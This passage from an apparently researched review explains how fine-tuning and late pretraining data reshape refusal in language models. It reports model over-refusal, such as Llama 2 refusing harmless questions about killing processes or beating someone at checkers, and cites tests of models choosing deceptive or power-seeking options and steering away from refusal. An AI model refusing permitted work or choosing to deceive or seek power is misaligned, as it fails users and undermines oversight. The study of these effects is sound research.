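$$L_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_r \mid x)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The SFT loss is averaged over the tokens of the chosen answer $y_c$ only, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison with the rejected answer $y_r$. $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so long answers aren't penalized just for their length. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't need a frozen reference copy of the model.

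Suppose $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for a refusal and 0.2 for a harmful answer. Their odds are 1 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4. The logistic function of $\log 4$ is 0.8, so the comparison term is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$. The SFT loss on the refusal is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$.

Nguyen and colleagues set the weight to 0.1, so the comparison would contribute only 0.02 to a total loss of about 0.72. Its gradient for raising the refusal's probability would be 4 percent as large as the SFT term's, and its gradient for lowering the harmful answer's probability would be 2.5 percent as large. At this weight, ORPO is mostly SFT on the chosen answers, with a small penalty on the rejected ones. That penalty might still matter, because neither SFT run directly made harmful answers less likely.

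### Whether the objective alone is responsible

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, reshapes refusal. They describe the data as fixed across methods, but the ORPO runs used different data from the SFT runs. Both SFT runs used 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset whose answers are labeled safe or unsafe. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so they built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails alone. The ORPO models were trained on nearly three times as many safety examples and none of the general instructions that made up 80 percent of the SFT data.

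That difference could explain much of ORPO's lower rate of harmful answers, particularly given the small weight on the comparison term. It doesn't so easily explain the lower over-refusal, since one would expect a model trained only on safety data to refuse more harmless requests. Many of the chosen answers may have been safe without being refusals, since BeaverTails labels safety and the preferred answer can be one that gives harmless advice. A control is missing, which is plain SFT on the same 11,179 chosen answers. If it matched ORPO's results, the data would be responsible.

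A comparison with better-matched data found much smaller differences. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four kinds of task data using six objectives. After training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, attacks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time against the ORPO models, 8.5 percent against the SFT models and 9.1 percent against the DPO models, averaged over different amounts of training. On engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, attack success rates for all six objectives were between 10.8 and 12.4 percent, with margins of error of nearly 2 points.

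Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that the objective matters more as training continues, and the gap on math data did widen. But at the largest training budget, ORPO reached only 60.0 percent accuracy on math, while a variant of SFT reached 73.5 percent with almost the same attack success rate (9.3 percent, against 8.7 for ORPO). ORPO may have preserved refusals partly by changing the model less. The methods also didn't train on the same information, because only the preference methods saw unsafe answers marked as rejected. These models could already refuse, so the experiment measured only how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

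Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, give better evidence that the objective matters when a model is first learning to refuse. They applied SFT to eight base models using Alpaca's general instructions, then trained them on about 27,000 pairs from SafeRLHF using several preference methods. SFT mainly made the models more useful, while the preference stage made them markedly safer. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model to refuse even when its SFT data had no deliberate safety examples.

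The size of the gain depended on the method. DPO made the models much safer but also raised over-refusal and lowered the quality of their answers. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of widening it indefinitely, caused little over-refusal but improved safety only slightly. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, adds a penalty when either answer's probability moves away from the reference model's, and it came close to DPO's safety without the extra over-refusal. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

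### How the refusal direction changes

Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each of their models, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each kind of training shifted the direction away from the base model's in a different way. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72. Recomputing one model's direction from different samples of the prompts gave cosines above 0.9, so the difference between methods is larger than sampling noise.

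In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. The two SFT runs shared their prompts and ORPO used different ones, so the choice of prompts can't explain this. Learning to reason before answering seems to have changed the direction more than learning from preferences did.

The refusal direction may differ in the reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models because they begin their answers to both harmful and harmless requests with the same thinking marker. Researchers usually measure the direction at the end of the prompt, when these models are about to start reasoning rather than refuse or comply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that point mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse or comply, so a model that always reasons first should have different activations there. This explanation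 fits Llama less well, because its reasoning-trained version often refused plainly harmful requests without writing out any reasoning, yet its direction was still distinct.

A steering test on the Gemma model trained with ORPO shows that the refusal direction still controls some refusals after preference training. Steering away from refusal cut over-refusal on XSTest from 31.6 to 20.4 percent, while harmful answers to a sample of 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 percent. Steering therefore removed about a third of the mistaken refusals and left most of the correct ones in place.

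Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each network that cause refusals by replacing a part's output on a harmful prompt with its output on a harmless one. In the Llama model trained with SFT, the strongest effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and this head worked against refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO, on a scale where 1 means that the replacement fully switches the model's preference between refusing and complying. The head's weaker effect against refusal after ORPO could help explain why the ORPO model complied less often. They tried to confirm this by steering the head in the SFT model, but the model only repeated the question or a single token, so the test was inconclusive.

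### How preferring a refusal can make refusals rarer

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the DPO loss falls but the chosen answers become less probable. The lost probability goes to other answers. When the chosen answer is a refusal, the probability can move to other refusals, which changes little for the user, or to answers that comply with the request, which makes the model less safe.

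A model with only three possible answers shows how this can happen. The model gives each answer a score, the dot product of its internal state with a fixed vector for that answer, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that the first number in each vector stands for how firmly the answer refuses and the second for how polite it is. A judge prefers the polite refusal to the blunt one:

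| Answer | Vector (firmness, politeness) | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | (2, 1) | −1 | 50% | 36% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 40% | 7% |
| Polite compliance | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 57% |

Training widens the gap by moving the internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), which makes the state less firm and more polite. An answer's score changes by the dot product of its vector with (−1, 1). For the polite refusal, this change is −2 + 1 = −1.

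If each point of score doubles an answer's weight, the three weights go from 50, 40 and 10 to 25, 5 and 40. Dividing each by their sum, 70, gives the last column. The polite refusal was 1.25 times as likely as the blunt one and is now 5 times as likely, so with $\beta = 1$ the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.22. But the model now refuses 43 percent of the time, down from 90 percent, because the compliant answer has more of the quality that distinguished the chosen refusal from the rejected one.

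The example keeps the answer vectors fixed. In real training they change too, which pushes the chosen answer's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that for one pair of single-token answers, the chosen answer's probability can't fall if the vectors change but the internal state stays fixed. Whether displacement occurs therefore depends on the balance between the effects of changing the vectors and changing the internal state. Their analysis shows that similarity between the chosen and rejected answers makes displacement more likely.

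"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) reports likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, even when small models are trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and within five training steps "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average. The reversal did not last in that model. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" and to "No" with a leading space, which the model treats as separate tokens. Whether displacement is harmful can therefore depend on when in training it is measured.

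### Training on refusals that lowered the refusal rate

To test the effect on safety, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, solely to make them refuse. They used about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test set. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred over non-refusals, and when both answers had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose between them.

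Since both models already refused most of these prompts, more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, both answers declined, in nearly the same words, to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, but Llama wrote the email after DPO.

The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness. Razin and colleagues then trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on those with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell both times. They may have exaggerated the drop by choosing the highest learning rate at which the loss still went down.

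Their remedy was to discard pairs whose answers the model represents too similarly. They measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = s_c \cdot s_r - \lVert s_c \rVert^2$$

Here $s_c$ is the sum of the model's final internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $s_r$ is the same sum for the rejected one. If $s_c = (2, 1)$ and $s_r = (3, 0)$, the score is 6 − 5 = 1. If $s_r$ instead points away from $s_c$, as with $s_r = (-1, 1)$, the score is −1 − 5 = −6. Higher scores predict more displacement. Ranking subsets of a general preference dataset by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability the chosen answers lost. Counting the characters that differed between the two answers did not predict this loss.

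The refusal experiment corrected the score for answer length and kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Most pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals score high, so the filter favors pairs that contain one of each. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs also raised them, but refusals declined again when more were kept.

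| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO on all pairs, plus an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger gain than with the SFT term |

The chosen answers still became much less probable after filtering, even though the models refused more. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Adding an SFT term, as ORPO does, preserved the probability of the chosen answers but raised the refusal rate less. The probability of a particular refusal is therefore a poor measure of how often a model refuses.

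Cherednichenko and Klypa found the same mismatch. In Gemma 2, the preferred answers became much less probable during DPO, yet DPO made the models in their experiments safer and more prone to over-refusal. Their training data paired safe answers with unsafe ones. A drop in the probability of preferred answers lowers refusals only when that probability shifts toward compliance, which is less likely when the pairs clearly separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

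### Choosing the pairs

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes a small test that used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on this kind of pair, with refusals from Google's Gemini as the chosen answers and Llama's own harmful answers as the rejected ones. The share of prompts that the model resisted rose from 32 to 73 percent on a set of about 2,000 involving demographic groups left out of the training data, and from 6 to 39 percent on prompts disguised in a way it hadn't seen in training.

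Even with clear contrasts, the wording of the refusals can matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small language model with human-written refusals as the chosen answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. The SFT model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training toward them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities. Instructing the model to write its own refusals, and using those as the chosen answers, avoided both problems. The report gives no figures for the comparison, but the result suggests that DPO can cause over-refusal when the chosen refusals are in an unfamiliar style, because the model has to change a great deal to produce them.

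Counting the pairs in a preference dataset that contain two refusals would show the risk of displacement, and counting the pairs in which a refusal lost to a compliant answer would show direct pressure to comply. Either could have contributed to Tülu 3's falling scores, but Lambert and colleagues don't report these counts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO-style methods and links it to pairs whose two responses the model can barely tell apart.

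### Rewarding safety without rewarding refusal

Preference training caused over-refusal before DPO existed. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant with reinforcement learning on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The people comparing answers to harmful requests tended to favor evasive answers, and the assistant learned to avoid controversial questions too. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety so that no single score had to measure both. Training used the safety score when a prompt was risky or an answer looked unsafe, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

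In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a similar division to compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. They first gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model light SFT on reasoning and answers from DeepSeek R1. They then trained versions of it with each method, using the same 2,000 prompts and matched computing power. A further version used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. For each method, they varied the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 percent.

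In reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues used a moderation classifier to score answers to harmful prompts and a general reward model to score answers to harmless ones. The safety reward was 1 if the classifier's highest harm score $s$ was below 0.1, and $1 - s$ otherwise. Refusing is the easiest way to earn this reward, though other answers can earn it too. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers became short, and the model began refusing harmless requests. After they added harmless prompts, refusing everything earned less reward.

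Safety was measured as the share of attacks the models resisted, and helpfulness as the share of XSTest's safe prompts they answered. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance of the two across the range of mixtures, and even without reasoning it did better than SFT with reasoning. As the share of harmful prompts grew, models trained with reinforcement learning became steadily safer and refused more, while those trained with SFT or DPO changed little.

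A likely reason is that reinforcement learning scores the answers the model currently writes. If the model starts refusing harmless requests, those refusals earn low rewards and training corrects them. SFT and DPO learn from a fixed set of answers, which may not include mistakes the model makes later. Displacement probably doesn't explain DPO's weaker result here, because Kim and colleagues added an SFT term to its loss. Their starting model could already follow instructions and refuse some requests, so the comparison only shows how well each method adjusts existing refusals at a small scale.

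## Late pretraining text and how much refusal survives later training

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can make a model refuse less, even when the training data have little to do with safety. How much less may depend on text the model saw before it learned to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested this by varying only the last stretch of pretraining. The models refused about equally often after SFT, but the same further training then reduced refusal much more in some than in others.

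### Six copies of one checkpoint

Lu and colleagues started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, saved after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of what had come before. Each copy received a different kind of text:

- web text from FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages
- web text from DCLM, a corpus with a different quality filter
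- normative text about how AI models should behave, including OpenAI's published rules for its models and surveys of users' values
- safety text, with harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts
- web pages about mathematics
- synthetic educational text

All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which were refusals. Next came the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset with ratings from an AI judge. Lu and colleagues ran both stages three times with different random seeds.

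An answer counted as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters. In a check on answers from the web and safety copies, WildGuard agreed with this phrase test on 97 to 99 percent of them.

### Refusal erosion and protection

A model can end up with a high refusal rate because it started high or because it lost little. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues measured refusal erosion, the drop in refusal rate between the SFT checkpoint and the end of the next stage. For a copy $c$ and a set of harmful prompts $b$, it is

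$$E_b(c) = R_b(\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_c^{\text{post}})$$

Here $R_b$ is the refusal rate on $b$, $\theta_c^{\text{SFT}}$ is the copy after SFT, and $\theta_c^{\text{post}}$ is the same copy after the further training. Protection is the amount by which a copy's erosion falls short of the web copy's:

$$P_b(c) = E_b(\text{web}) - E_b(c)$$

On XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, the web copy's refusal rate fell 51.9 percentage points during DPO and the safety copy's fell 35.7, so the protection is 16.2 points. After DPO, the web copy refused about 104 fewer prompts and the safety copy about 71 fewer.

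| Harmful prompts | Erosion, no extra text | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection from safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

*Percentage points lost during DPO, averaged over three runs.*

The first column shows results for the 49-billion-token checkpoint after SFT and DPO, with no additional pretraining. This model lost the most refusal, so even additional pretraining on ordinary web text helped a little. About two thirds of the safety text's advantage over web text comes from XSTest, the smallest of the three sets.

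The safety copy refused harmful prompts slightly less often than the web copy after SFT, but clearly more often after DPO. After SFT, the safety copy refused 88.2 percent on average and the web copy 89.5 percent. Subtracting the drop in each copy's refusal rate during DPO gives 64.2 percent for the safety copy and 57.3 percent for the web copy.

Lu and colleagues describe the copies as closely matched after SFT. They found no statistically significant difference in refusal between the safety copy and any other, but three runs per copy are too few to detect a small difference. The match in general ability is even less informative, because the copies scored about 25 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing among the four options would give the same score. A developer using standard tests to compare these copies would have seen little reason to prefer one, partly because some of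 the tests were too hard for all of them.

### The same difference under reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues then replaced DPO with RLVR, training the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web and safety copies learned the task about equally well, going from almost no correct answers to 59.4 and 58.7 percent, respectively. During this training, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's fell by 6.1.

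| Training after SFT | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

The Chatbot Arena run used about a third as many DPO steps, which is probably why both copies lost less refusal. In both DPO experiments, the safety copy lost about three quarters as much refusal as the web copy.

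The arithmetic results make it unlikely that the safety copy kept its refusals because it was harder to train in general. DPO also changed the two copies' weights by almost exactly the same relative amount. Lu and colleagues looked at the refusal direction for an explanation, but their measurement did not clearly separate the copies. They have not yet explained what the safety text changed inside the model.

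### Why copied refusal phrases are an unlikely explanation

Two results count against the simplest explanation, which is that the safety text contained many refusals and that extra practice with phrases such as "I'm sorry" made refusals harder to remove. Extra practice should have raised the refusal rate after SFT, but the safety copy refused no more than the others. Copies with more refusal phrases in their text also didn't keep more of their refusals.

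Lu and colleagues sampled 4,000 documents from each corpus and searched them for several groups of keywords. The normative text contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but it reduced the erosion of refusal only slightly on AdvBench and XSTest and increased it on BeaverTails. The DCLM text also contained a fair number of refusal phrases but gave no protection. The safety text stood out for its harmful scenarios and its criticism of unsafe answers, so Lu and colleagues suggest that refusals that come with reasons may survive later training better than refusal phrases alone.

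The results for the synthetic educational text complicate this idea. Although it was not written to teach safety, it gave strong protection on XSTest and some on BeaverTails. After DPO, the copy trained on it had an average refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's. Text other than critiques of unsafe answers can therefore also help, and whatever the two corpora have in common may matter more than the critiques. Removing the critiques from the safety text, or removing its refusals and keeping the critiques, would test the critiques' role directly.

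The safety corpus had only 219 million unique tokens, so the safety copy made 2.3 passes through it. A single pass gave most of the same protection, so repetition doesn't explain the result either.

### Order and amount

Lu and colleagues tested whether the safety text had to come last by training two more copies on both the DCLM text and the safety text, in opposite orders. Both copies were therefore trained on the same billion tokens before SFT.

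| Order of the two texts | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

*Percentage points of refusal lost during DPO.*

On average, the copy that ended with safety text lost 20.9 points and the copy that ended with web text lost 35.9, so 500 million tokens of web text canceled the benefit of the safety text before them. Curiously, SFT also came after the safety text but did not cancel its benefit. The SFT data included refusals, which may have built on what the model had learned from the safety text, but Lu and colleagues did not test SFT without refusals.

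The result also held when Lu and colleagues repeated the web and safety comparison in a second model family, using Pythia 1B from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens. The web copy's refusal rate fell 25.3 points during DPO, and the safety copy's fell 10.5. The copies were less closely matched after SFT this time, with the web copy refusing 84.3 percent of the time and the safety copy 79.6 percent, but the safety copy again started lower and finished higher.

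The effect faded when the safety text made up a smaller share of training. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways, by starting from later OLMo checkpoints and by using less text at the early one:

| Pretraining before the extra text | Extra text | Extra text as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
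| 4 trillion tokens | 500 million tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |
| 49 billion tokens | 50 million tokens | 0.102% | Clear |
| 49 billion tokens | 5 million tokens | 0.010% | Near zero |

The 9.1 in the first row is higher than the 8.2 reported earlier because these figures include test prompts that also appear in the safety text's sources, as nearly a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts do. The result at 504 billion tokens is very uncertain because the protection varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

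Lu and colleagues conclude that safety text's share of training matters more than its number of tokens. The table fits that conclusion, but both copies of the late checkpoint refused more than 99 percent of AdvBench prompts even after DPO, so the safety text had almost no loss of refusal to prevent on that set. A fairer test would give the late checkpoint the same 1 percent share, which would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text.

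### Costs and limits

Many of the retained refusals are ones the model should have lost. On OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts, the safety copy's refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web copy's, compared with a difference of only 3.1 points on AdvBench's harmful prompts. The safety text seems to have preserved a broad tendency to refuse suspicious-looking requests without making the model better at telling which ones are harmful. The two Pythia copies refused harmless prompts equally often, so this side effect may be avoidable.

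The additional refusals also didn't clearly reduce harm. By WildGuard's ratings, the copies differed at most weakly in how often their answers were harmful. A possible reason is that a small model from an early checkpoint often gives useless answers when it complies, so replacing them with refusals prevents little harm. The safety copy also scored about 0.9 points lower on four tests of general ability.

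### Whether larger models lose refusals too

A 32-point loss is large compared with the 2-to-6-point drop in Tülu 3's safety score during DPO. The comparison isn't exact, because Tülu 3's preference data included safety prompts, while UltraFeedback is meant for general helpfulness. Larger models may also retain refusal behavior better.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning on math and code did little damage to safety in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. It rose by 24.8 points in two models that other teams had trained with supervised fine-tuning on math reasoning.

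The average includes models that had never learned to refuse reliably, and their gains offset small losses in other models. The biggest improvement was in a math-specialized base model, whose harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts fell from 62.6 to 38.0 percent. On the same prompts, the 32-billion-parameter chat model rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The two SFT models that started from the same chat model did much worse, reaching 27.5 and 50.3 percent. The SFT teams used their own data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

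Cho and colleagues also argue mathematically that this kind of training should leave safety unchanged. The best solution to the training objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the answer's chance of earning the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. On a harmful request, neither a refusal nor a harmful answer solves a math problem, so $g$ is 0 for both and their probabilities stay the same.

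The argument treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for arithmetic and for harmful requests. Training on arithmetic can therefore change how the model responds to harmful requests, and the 16.9-point loss in the small OLMo model is an example. That model also had to learn its task almost from nothing, while Qwen2.5 could already solve many math problems. A model that has less to learn may need to change less, and so lose less of its refusal behavior.

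### Safety text throughout pretraining

Maini and colleagues, who developed Safety Pretraining, also trained models that behaved alike at first and differed after more training. After instruction tuning, all their models complied with few harmful requests. Training on harmless math problems then nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model with standard pretraining, to 38.8 percent. The rate rose much less for the models that had seen safety text during pretraining.

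Maini and colleagues added what they call moral education to the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues described earlier. This method turns the dialogues into articles explaining why something is harmful, and adding it brought the rate down from 25.1 to 20.0 percent. The articles give reasons for refusing outside a conversation, so the improvement fits the idea that refusal phrases are not all that matters.

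Their best result, 8.4 percent, also depended on a change to how the model writes its answers. During pretraining, they inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Introducing the marker only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30 percent after the math training, so the model needed to learn the marker during pretraining for the method to work well.

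Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal, but *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples of it from their released model. The model refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and refused to design an advertisement for diapers.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and added the same kinds of safety text either from the start, after 20 percent of training, or after 60 percent. Before the safety text was introduced, the models saw only text that a filter had rated safe. With ordinary sampling, the model that began receiving safety text at 20 percent was the most robust after fine-tuning on harmless math problems.

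This result doesn't contradict the finding that safety text has to come last, because all three models were trained on safety text until the end of pretraining. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when ordinary text follows it. It does suggest that adding safety text late isn't always enough, since starting at 60 percent was worse than starting at 20. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also meant more safety text in total. However, the model that had it from the beginning did not do best, so more was not always better.

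The same pattern appears in training unrelated to refusal. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed text about music into the pretraining of small models, then trained them on music and finally on chemistry. The early mixing made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text right after the music training, but it reduced how much they forgot during the chemistry training. When the total amount of music text was fixed, dividing it between pretraining and the music training worked better than putting it all in the music training. The difference that Lu and colleagues found may therefore reflect a more general effect, in which early exposure to a type of data helps models retain what they later learn from it.

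### Documents about how a model should behave

Other researchers add text about an AI's values and conduct. In *Model spec midtraining* (2026), Li and colleagues train a model on synthetic documents about the behavior a developer wants. They do this between general pretraining and SFT, a stage often called midtraining, to influence what the model learns from later examples. For instance, if several motives could explain why an assistant declined a request, the documents might make the model more likely to learn the intended one.

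Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added stories and articles about well-behaved AIs to the training of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on questions with two options, one of them harmful, such as deceiving people or seeking power. After identical SFT and DPO, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model chose the harmful option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the added documents.

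In this experiment, adding the documents only in the last 1 percent of training had a similar effect to adding them throughout. In one comparison, the model made harmful choices 15.2 percent of the time with the late documents and 13.2 percent of the time with documents throughout. The late version used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text after 550 billion tokens of other training, a share of roughly 0.1 percent. Lu and colleagues found an uncertain effect on refusal at that share. However, the questions in this experiment were close in subject to the documents, which may have made the answers easier to influence.

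OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. After SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, the documents still had a small effect on similar multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved ones mostly gave similar results. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a significant difference on average. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped refusals from SFT survive.

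*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested later training that contradicted the documents. The models chose crews for trading ships, and the documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximized profit. Initially, the fine-tuning examples fit both motives. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed it in 90 percent of the test cases where the motives conflicted. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13 percent, though the model still described and endorsed the charter when asked about it.

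The documents also helped the model follow two rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. It followed them 53 percent of the time with the documents and 19 percent without them, even though it had fully learned the rules that fine-tuning did demonstrate. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two rules without examples of models following them.

These results suggest that late pretraining text is better at reinforcing a behavior that fine-tuning also teaches than at replacing the fine-tuning. In the OLMo experiment, it reinforced refusal, which every copy also learned from the same SFT examples. The later training in that experiment was not designed to make the models comply with harmful requests. Preference pairs that favored compliance would be a much harder test, and a small number of them might undo the protection as easily as 164 examples undid the charter.

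## Refusals of harmless requests, stage by stage

A model that keeps its refusals through later training may also keep the mistaken ones, as the OLMo copy trained on late safety text did. In models with public checkpoints, over-refusal mostly appears during SFT. Preference optimization then removes much of it, although reinforcement learning can bring some back. Over-refusal depends on both the number of safety examples and whether the training data include harmless requests that look harmful.

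### Prompts that differ by a word

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models with contrasting safe and unsafe prompts. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process is safe, but replacing the process with a person makes it unsafe. The test has 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing safe ones. A model that processes the whole sentence should answer the safe version and refuse the unsafe one.

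XSTest (2023) labeled the answers of several models by hand. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. In one partial refusal, the model was asked how to kill time at an airport, and it declined to suggest anything harmful before listing some pastimes. It did worst on violent words in a safe setting, where it fully refused 24 of 25 prompts. It refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, even though it acknowledged that the question might be about a video game.

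Llama 2 fully or partly refused every unsafe prompt. An early Mistral 7B chat model fully refused under 1 percent of the safe prompts but only 23.5 percent of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 did much better than either, fully refusing 6.4 percent of the safe prompts and 97.5 percent of the unsafe ones.

These Llama 2 figures come from tests with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing it cut full refusals of safe prompts from 38 to 14 percent. The weights were the same, so training alone can't explain the 38 percent, and a fair comparison between checkpoints needs the same system prompt for each.

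### How a word comes to predict refusal

Röttger and colleagues attribute the mistakes to lexical overfitting, in which a model relies too heavily on particular words. Even without its system prompt, Llama 2 refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers, which suggests that the word "beat" triggered the refusal.

A small hypothetical dataset shows how training could cause a model to refuse harmless requests. The dataset pairs 100 harmful requests with refusals and 10,000 ordinary requests with answers. The word "kill" appears in 20 of the harmful requests and one of the ordinary ones, so 95 percent of the requests containing it are paired with refusals. The model can lower its loss by making a refusal more likely whenever "kill" appears, and almost nothing in the data penalizes it for ignoring the rest of the sentence.

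Adding 20 answered questions about killing processes, weeds and time lowers the share of "kill" prompts that lead to a refusal to 20 of 41, or 49 percent. The word is now nearly useless for predicting refusals, so the model has to learn from what the user wants to kill.

Röttger and colleagues could not check this explanation against Llama 2 because Meta had not published its fine-tuning data. Researchers who control the data can test the explanation more directly by changing the number of safety examples or adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

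### More safety examples, more mistaken refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Each example paired a harmful request, taken from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture and found similar results with LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

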